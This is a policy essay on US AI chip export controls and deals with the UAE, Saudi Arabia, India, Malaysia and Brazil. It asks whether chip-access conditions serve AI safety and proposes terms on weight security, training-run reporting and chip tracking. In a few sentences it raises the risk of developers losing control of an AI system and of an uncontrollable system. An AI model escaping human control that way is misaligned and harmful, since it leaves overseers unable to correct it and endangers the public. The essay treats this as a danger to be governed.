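Nvidia has long argued that restricting American chips drives buyers to rivals such as Huawei, and the strongest evidence comes from China. By June 2026 Huawei and other local makers had overtaken Nvidia there, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). But the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had barred Nvidia's best chips from China, and Beijing then held up imports of the H200, which BIS did allow. Middle powers have not shut out American chips in this way, so China's experience is weak evidence of what Egypt or Brazil would do.

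Elsewhere the evidence is mixed. Malaysia showed interest in Ascend chips in May 2025 and again in September 2026, both times before the American licence requirement. After the United States imposed the requirement, Malaysia told its operators to comply. Egypt fits the argument better, because it is in Country Group D:4 and has needed licences for advanced chips since 2023. Yet it apparently chose American companies as soon as they made a serious offer, which suggests that slow or absent American sellers push buyers away more than licences do.

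The argument that Huawei can't supply the buyers whom export controls drive away is convincing for large projects. Stargate UAE should hold about two million H100-equivalents in 2028, more than five times what Huawei's production target for 2026 would supply. But Huawei can fill a ministry's order for 2,000 chips from a few days' production. So Washington has the most leverage over the Gulf campuses and the least over small government clouds, where a sale would earn China little but would start to build a base of engineers who know Huawei's software.

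The two groups of American officials in 2025 could both have been right, but about different customers. Washington can bargain hard over a gigawatt campus because the buyer has no other supplier. But it could lose a small government cloud customer by imposing a six-month wait for a licence, and the security conditions would protect only a few thousand chips. BIS had addressed this problem in the Diffusion Rule by exempting orders of up to about 1,700 H100s, but it gave the listed countries no similar exemption in November 2026.

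The argument could change after 2027 if Huawei's output grew faster than Chinese demand. Huawei could then export chips in large numbers, and governments that resented American terms could buy from it instead. The price rises suggest that this will not happen soon.

### Open-weight models and rented compute

A country can also reduce the number of chips it needs. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their models, so a ministry can download one instead of paying to train its own. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, are 671 billion numbers, which take up about 671 gigabytes when stored at 8 bits each. One server with eight Nvidia H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the whole model. A server with eight Ascend 910Bs has 512 gigabytes, so the model would need two.

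A country can run a basic national AI service on very few chips by downloading a Chinese model, and nobody can take the downloaded model back. Serving more users requires more processors, however. The model also becomes outdated, and getting the next version depends on a Chinese company continuing to give its work away. Washington might object too. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would warn about the consequences of using American chips to train or run Chinese models, though no published American rule stops a foreign ministry from running DeepSeek for its own citizens.

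Most countries can avoid import licences by renting compute abroad. The November 2026 rule restricts remote access only for companies from China, the other D:5 countries and Macau, so a Brazilian laboratory can still rent Nvidia's newest chips from an American cloud, or the idle H100s in India's national pool. But suppliers have more power over renters than over owners. Chips in a Brazilian data centre would keep working if Washington stopped new sales, while a cloud company can close an account in minutes. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to the Indian refiner Nayara Energy after the European Union imposed sanctions on it, and restored them after Nayara went to court. A country can limit this risk by renting from providers in several places, though nearly all of them use American chips.

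### Chips designed at home

Designing a chip is far easier than manufacturing one, and companies in South Korea, such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions, already design AI processors. Their chips could weaken Nvidia's pricing power but would do much less to reduce BIS's leverage, because a competitive chip still requires an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory and American design software. The November rule also makes it harder for a designer based in one of the five listed countries to convince a manufacturer such as TSMC that a powerful chip falls outside the controls.

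Huawei shows how long full independence takes. It lost access to TSMC's factories in 2020 and had to move its production to SMIC. Years later, SemiAnalysis still counted a stockpile of TSMC-made processors among Huawei's supplies, even though Huawei had a huge home market, thousands of chip engineers and heavy state support. Malaysia or Brazil could design a useful chip for cameras, cars or small AI models within a few years, but not a substitute for Nvidia's.

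### Pooling compute among middle powers

Countries that can't each afford a large cluster could build one together. The European Union has gone furthest. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund to help build up to five "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a "CERN for AI", a joint laboratory modelled on the European physics centre, at a cost of €30–35 billion over its first three years. A group of rich countries could afford that, but Epoch AI expects the first gigawatt at Abu Dhabi to cost about as much, so the money would buy one site of the size that a single Gulf state is already building.

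A joint buyer would still depend on American designers, since the chips would almost certainly come from Nvidia or AMD. But it can place larger orders, which helps when chips are scarce, and it can choose where to put them. A European-owned cluster in Portugal needs no American licence today, and a Brazilian university with a share of its computing time could use it remotely without one.

Members would also have to agree on who uses the machines first, which is hard when a single training run can occupy a whole cluster for months. If they admitted a listed country, the host could end up on the list too. A European host that let in Brazilian or Malaysian users would have to check who was behind them, or risk needing licences for its own chips.

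## Do the conditions serve AI safety or only alignment with one bloc?

Nearly all American conditions on chips concern who owns the customer, where the chips are and what the host country does for the United States. Very few concern the models trained on the chips. For example, a European host that let Malaysian researchers use a shared cluster would have to find out whether any of them worked for a Chinese company, but not what they were training.

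AI safety is broader than alignment with one bloc. People of any nationality could steal or misuse a model, and a developer in California could lose control of its own system as easily as one in Shenzhen. A condition on chips can reduce these dangers and also serve American interests, so the important question is how far the two overlap.

### What each country got and promised

The table sorts each country's promises by subject, and includes some that are vague or have no legal force.

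| Country | American concession | Diversion | Cyber security | Chinese vendors | Investment | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Licence-free chips for its government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies | Its own export controls; cooperation with BIS | Contract and licence terms, unpublished | G42 dropped Huawei | Over $1.4 trillion in the United States | Help against Iran; Pax Silica |
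| Saudi Arabia | Licence for Humain to buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips | Licence terms, unpublished | Licence terms, unpublished | Humain ruled out Huawei | Nearly $1 trillion | Nothing tied to chips |
| India | Nothing new; its companies still need no licence | Vague cooperation on export controls | Nothing | Nothing specific | Intends to buy $500 billion of American goods | Pax Silica; light regulation of AI |
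| Malaysia | Nothing; licence requirement since November 2026 | Permits for chips leaving the country; alignment with American controls (not in force) | Nothing | Cooperation against blacklisted firms (not in force) | About $70 billion (not in force) | US may end the trade agreement over rival deals (not in force) |
| Brazil | Nothing; licence requirement since November 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

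Cyber security is the subject closest to AI safety, but no government has published a promise about it. Promises to prevent diversion are more common but did not lead to better chip access. Malaysia made the firmest ones and enforced some of them, yet BIS put it under the same licence requirement as Brazil, which had promised nothing. Five countries are too few to establish a pattern, and Malaysia's Chinese customers probably explain its treatment. Still, these cases give Brazil no reason to start seizing servers.

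### Five safety goals and the terms that serve them

Governments that wanted chip deals to make AI safer would want to protect model weights, because a thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model. They would also want to deny compute to dangerous users, such as groups trying to build weapons or run cyberattacks. They would want to know about large training runs, so that officials can ask questions before a powerful model exists. They would need testing and incident reporting to learn what a finished model can do and when something has gone wrong. They might also need the ability to slow development if tests showed that the safeguards were not ready.

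| Safety goal | Diffusion Rule (never enforced, now rescinded) | Published and in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Export licence for the weights of the largest closed models; storage and staff standards | No term |
| Denying compute to dangerous users | Licences, customer checks, bans on some uses | Licences for buyers from China and other D:5 countries, and for renting them large amounts of compute; Entity List; bans on weapons uses |
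| Visibility of large training runs | BIS permission for the largest runs in middle-group countries | No term; BIS sees some chip sales |
| Testing and incident reporting | No term for models | No term |
| Ability to slow development | Limits on chips in most countries, but not on the world total | No term; BIS can refuse chips to particular buyers |

The greatest loss was in the protection of model weights. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS (2025) required authorised operators to keep the weights of the largest closed models on machines that held no other organisation's data. Operators also had to work out the rate at which each connection to a model needed to send data, and cap it there. If a thief could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to put a narrow, tested interface in front of it.

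The six-month test was stricter than it sounds. A closed model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would be about 671 gigabytes, and six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so any connection that could send more than about 43 kilobytes a second would have failed. A few hundred people reading answers at once would need that much, so nearly every popular model would have run behind a connection that fast. The rule would have helped against theft by someone from any country, including an insider at an American company. The rescission in November 2026 eliminated it.

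Denying compute to dangerous users is the safety aim that has survived best, though BIS mostly identifies those users by nationality. Country Group D:5 includes Iran, North Korea and Russia as well as China, so the list is not arbitrary. But an Indian data centre can rent 1,000 H100s to an unknown company from Panama without an American licence, unless the seller knows of a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. Friendly countries also get easier terms on weapons themselves. When BIS let the Emirati armed forces buy AI chips without a licence, it also lifted some restrictions on supplying missile projects in the UAE, according to the Federal Register notice.

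G42's case shows how little visibility into large training runs is left. The 35,000 GB300 chips in its November 2025 licence can perform about 8.8 × 10¹⁹ 16-bit operations a second, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 13 days at full speed or 40 days at a third of it. Under the Diffusion Rule, G42 would have needed BIS's permission for such a run. No published rule now requires it to seek permission or report the run. The secret terms of its licence might, but they would not cover the chips it has been able to buy without a licence since July 2026.

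There is no public record of chip-access conditions that require safety testing. The reports BIS sought under the Diffusion Rule covered lost chips and changes of customer. Microsoft's contract with G42 mentions responsible AI, but the companies have not published what that involves. India pledged to adopt rules that advance innovation, which, if anything, suggests a move away from mandatory tests.

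No deal lets anyone slow AI development as a whole. BIS can delay G42 or Omnia, but the chips it withholds go to another buyer. The Diffusion Rule would have slowed middle-group countries while pushing compute towards the United States, where the largest training runs already took place.

### The theory behind using chips for safety

The idea of governing AI through chips is older than most of these deals. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms because large clusters are hard to hide, sellers can refuse particular buyers, officials can count chips, and only a few companies make them.

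Sastry and colleagues describe three things governments could do with this control. They could gain visibility, for instance by having cloud companies report very large computing jobs or by keeping an international register of chips. They could influence who gets compute, and how quickly. They could also enforce rules, by refusing chips to offenders or, with suitable hardware, by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. American policy since 2022 has mostly focused on which countries get compute.

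The same authors warn that compute does not determine what a model can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a small specialised model, for example in biology, may be dangerous after a fairly cheap training run. Compute thresholds also become outdated. In January 2025, BIS chose 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for identifying the most advanced models. Stargate UAE should have about two million H100-equivalents in 2028, enough to perform that many operations in 14 hours at full speed.

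Several writers have since turned the theory into proposals. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), modelled on Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a US-led coalition that would regulate its own developers, try to stop harmful abilities from spreading, and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) goes further, proposing a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import advanced chips only if inspectors had certified its regulation of advanced AI.

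A country could meet Belfield's condition whichever bloc it favoured, unlike the conditions in the current deals. Malaysia, for example, would qualify by supervising its developers and data centres well, without having to show how many of its customers were Chinese.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would give the decisions to a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN, and leave enforcement to national governments. Offenders could lose export privileges, chip-design software or firmware updates. Such a council would remove the main suspicion about American terms, that Washington profits from the terms it writes. But Washington would have to give up discretion it has used freely, and it has no obvious reason to do so.

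Two works from April 2026 disagree about what stands in the way of safety conditions on chip exports. *The Open-Weight Paradox* holds that the limiting factor is adoption more than technology. It suggests a "safety-conditioned export framework", in which chipmakers would gain markets by building checks into their products and governments would gain oversight. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the international proposals depend on tools nobody has yet built to the necessary standard, including meters that record how much computing a chip has done and cryptographic proof that a developer kept within a limit.

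They are probably both right, but about different tools. Verifying a chip's location looks close to practical. A Washington Examiner column argues that Nvidia would only need to update its chips' firmware. Proving what a chip computed without exposing the customer's data is much further off.

Location checks are useful for safety as well as against smuggling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that governments could rule out secret training of a dangerous model if they could account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips were being used for something else. Every chip that goes missing from a warehouse in Johor weakens that assurance, wherever it goes. This is the strongest reason to count American efforts against chip diversion as safety work, although BIS undertook them for other reasons.

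More ambitious checks would have to wait for new hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a sequence in which governments first require verifiable chips for certain uses, then monitor the factories and register all powerful chips with an international body. The chips now going to the Gulf were not built for such checks, but buyers replace chips every few years, so a supplier could require them to accept the new hardware in their next order.

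### What nuclear cooperation agreements suggest

US law already attaches safety terms to exports of nuclear technology. Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the United States cannot cooperate with a country on nuclear energy until the two have signed an agreement with certain safeguards. Christopher Ford, whose State Department bureau negotiated these agreements during the first Trump administration, explains the system in *Negotiating Nuclear Security*. The partner must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and promise not to use the help to develop weapons. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must agree to the text, and Congress can block it. The United States has 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries.

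Some of the countries buying AI chips have also negotiated nuclear agreements with the United States. In 2009 the UAE accepted terms that officials call the "Gold Standard": it agreed to the IAEA's most thorough inspections and gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing plutonium, the two routes to bomb material. A government that accepted foreign inspectors in its reactors might accept them in its data centres. Saudi Arabia refused both terms when Ford's bureau asked for them. Ford infers from press coverage of Saudi Arabia's more recent nuclear agreement that the second Trump administration did not insist on them.

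The legal minimum for reactor exports is the part of the nuclear regime most worth copying. An American president cannot sell a reactor to an ally without inspections, even in return for investment, whereas the Commerce Secretary can add a company to the UAE's licence-free list without asking it to accept any published security standard. Ford also reports that other nuclear suppliers demand less, which weakens the American position. Washington has far fewer competitors in AI chips, so it could ask for more on chips than on reactors, but it asks for less, at least on safety.

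The comparison with nuclear safeguards fails because data centres have no equivalent of the IAEA and their use is harder to inspect. An IAEA inspector can measure how far a uranium sample has been enriched and infer a good deal about its possible use, but a chip that has just trained a model for designing pathogens is physically identical to one that has sorted holiday photographs. A reactor also has one operator and a small number of fuel deliveries, while a cloud company may have thousands of customers who change from hour to hour.

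The nuclear bargain is also more balanced than the conditions on chip access. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states that already had nuclear weapons agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament in good faith. Many countries think those states have done too little to disarm, but the United States has made chip buyers no promise at all about how its own companies will develop AI.

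Written terms did not always work for reactors either. Ford recounts that China used Western reactor-design software to help its navy's nuclear propulsion programme, despite a 2015 agreement that American officials had defended as a way of managing that risk. The United States responded in October 2018 with much stricter export rules. The software escaped control because China could copy it. A thief could copy model weights in the same way, so chip deals that covered only hardware would leave the weights exposed.

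Specialists also disagree about how hard to push. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Center on Global Energy Policy, 2020) recommends changes to how Washington negotiates, meant to make it more effective in nuclear commerce without giving up its main aims. A supplier that loses a sale over its conditions also loses its influence over that buyer. This risk is smaller for chips until Huawei or another supplier can fill large orders.

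### Loyalty, money and exemptions

The terms Washington has negotiated give reason to doubt that it would use chips in this way. It widened access for the two countries that pledged the most money, but this is weak evidence because they were also the only two in the table that needed licences before November 2026 and so had something to gain. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) offers better evidence. Commerce reportedly approved the November 2025 sales only after pressing the UAE to carry out its investment pledges. The article finds no new Emirati security commitments in exchange for the July 2026 rule, and no visible concession on ties with China or Russia.

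The Emiratis reportedly promised that G42 would become an American company with mostly American investors. That would give the US government more oversight than if G42 only had a registered office in Delaware. But the promise is about ownership, and it would serve safety only if the government then used its authority over G42 to set safety rules.

Bargaining for money also hurts safety, because a buyer will concede only so much for chips. If Washington demands a lot of investment, it can get less on inspections. The UAE may expect good returns on its American investments, in which case agreeing to them was a small concession. Still, American negotiators have limited time with Emirati officials, and they evidently used some of it on the investment schedule.

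The exemptions for American companies are harder to justify on safety grounds than on security grounds. American law applies to these companies everywhere, which is a good reason to trust them not to smuggle chips. But they also train most of the world's leading models, and a model can be dangerous whatever its developer's nationality. Defenders can fairly reply that domestic law should regulate American developers, but then the export rules contribute to safety only at foreign companies.

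Washington has also changed the terms faster than operators can build data centres that meet them. Before the war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt data centre, according to Just Security. In the 22 months from January 2025, BIS published the Diffusion Rule, dropped it, and set new terms for China, the UAE and five other countries. An operator that had begun building to the Diffusion Rule's security standards would have finished just as BIS abolished them. Other operators now have little reason to spend money on meeting standards that may not last.

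Secrecy makes this worse, because other governments cannot copy a standard they have never seen. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a data centre's guard schedule would help burglars, but BIS published the categories of protection in the Diffusion Rule without revealing any schedules. In May 2025 a guide to judging chip deals from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) predicted that governments would not disclose many of the details, and advised observers to look at chip numbers, beneficiaries, security measures and concessions. Eighteen months later the chip numbers and beneficiaries are largely public, but the security measures are not.

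### Resentment and wider agreements

Any worldwide agreement on AI would need the help of countries that host large clusters, because inspectors would have to visit those clusters. Humiliating terms may make these countries less willing to help. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* objects to the old country limits partly on psychological grounds. It argues that most middle powers were never likely to lead in AI, but that "you are not allowed to try" offends a country far more than "you were never going to win anyway".

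The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that Washington help partners get useful AI applications, so that fewer of them would want their own compute for advanced models. This would avoid part of this conflict and help safety, since fewer sites would hold valuable model weights. It might not satisfy governments that want independence as well as services.

Resentment has so far done Washington little harm. Malaysia left its trade agreement in limbo but told its data centres to obey the American rule, and 35 countries signed the Pax Silica summit's statement on AI in June 2026. The harm could come later, if the United States asked the same governments for something only they could give. Anwar has already ruled out any condition that would shut out Chinese investors. A request to open a Johor data centre to international safety inspectors would be different, but Malaysian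 officials might find it hard to tell the two requests apart if both came from Washington.

Negotiating country by country also encourages governments to see every condition as something to bargain over. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment compared this "horse-trading" with a system of published country tiers and preferred a modified version of the Biden tiers. Tiers have an advantage for safety because a government can see how much more chip access a better standard would bring. The Biden tiers did not show this well because they had no procedure for countries to move up.

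### Is keeping compute from rivals a safety gain?

American officials could answer that all this misses the main point, which is that a hostile government with powerful AI is itself a danger. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this reason for the November 2026 rule. If fewer chips reach China, its military gets weaker tools. American developers also keep a lead, and can use some of it to work on safety without being overtaken.

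The controls have clearly reduced China's compute. Estimates of the two countries' shares imply that the United States has roughly 15 times as much. How long a lead that gives depends on how fast developers reduce the compute needed for a given result. If that amount fell by two-thirds every year, a country with a fifteenth of the compute would need about two and a half years to match the leader's current results (3^2.5 ≈ 15.6).

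The actual gap is much smaller, at some number of months and shrinking, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*. The paper argues that the controls pushed Chinese researchers, including DeepSeek's, to use their chips more efficiently. The comparison is rough, because a country's total chip stock doesn't show the size of its best laboratory's cluster, and Chinese developers also rented chips abroad until November 2026. Without the controls, the gap might have closed altogether. But the evidence suggests that they have gained months, so the policy has to be judged by what happens in that time.

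The argument that export controls serve AI safety is weakest where it assumes that American developers will use their lead for safety testing. No export rule requires them to, and competition among American companies gives each a reason not to. Washington has also been willing to give up some of that lead by licensing chip sales to China.

Denying China chips also reduces only some of the dangers. It makes a Chinese military model less capable, and makes it less likely that a careless Chinese laboratory will build the first uncontrollable system. It does not prevent an accident at an American company or the theft of weights from a poorly guarded American cluster in the Gulf. It may also hinder agreements between the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the two countries that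 would cap the size of training runs and check compliance by tracking chips. China would have to open its data centres to inspection, and might refuse if it suspected that the inspectors wanted to hold it back. But China would have less reason to negotiate if it had plenty of chips. The reply is therefore right about misuse by hostile states, but the rest of AI safety depends on other measures.

### What a deal with real safety terms would contain

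A better agreement could start from the Diffusion Rule, since BIS has already written the clauses on model weights, staff and intrusion. If the United States negotiated such an agreement for a large site like the campus in Abu Dhabi, every operator there, American or Emirati, would follow the same security standard. An assessor employed by neither government would publish a yearly verdict, leaving out sensitive details.

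The host and BIS would share a register of chips, which Malaysia has in effect already requested. Each chip's location would be checked periodically, and inspectors would examine machines chosen at random. The New Lines Institute's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* suggests writing chip trackers into the two countries' rules and basing the strictness of controls on how often and how recently chips had been diverted. An operator could then lose or regain its standing through its own conduct, which Malaysian companies cannot do under the November 2026 rule.

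Operators would also report large training runs in advance. They could identify these runs without reading the customer's data, because a job that occupies thousands of tightly connected chips for weeks is very likely to be training. Each notice would name the developer and list the planned compute and tests. The reporting threshold would have to rise with the size of the largest known runs, or the operator of a site like Stargate UAE would be filing notices almost every day.

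Before customers at the site could use a new model of that size, its developer would give both governments the results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. Developers would also report stolen weights, serious misuse and loss of control within a fixed number of days. The host should want this reporting for its own protection, because if a model running in Abu Dhabi attacked someone else's network, the Emirati government would need to know before the victim contacted it.

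A clause on slowing down AI development would be the hardest to write. Operators can stop a training run by cutting off access to the chips, so the two governments could agree that either may halt a run for 30 days after a serious incident. But the developer could move the run to Texas, so the clause would have little effect unless the same rule applied there, and eventually in China.

In return, the host would need firm commitments. The agreement could set the number of chips, a maximum time between order and delivery, and the penalties for each kind of breach. For poorer countries, *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes that development banks pay for the first chips with built-in checks, for uses such as health systems and farm advice. Countries not ready for a full agreement could begin with a non-binding memorandum. Ford says the United States has signed such memoranda on nuclear energy with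 at least 12 countries, to help them develop their own regulators first.

Congress would have to set the minimum terms in law, as it did for reactors, or the next Commerce Secretary could trade them for investment. American companies might be harder to persuade than the UAE, because they will use most of the campus and would have to report their own training runs. Most of these duties would cost the UAE less than a trillion-dollar pledge, and it accepted stricter ones for its nuclear programme.
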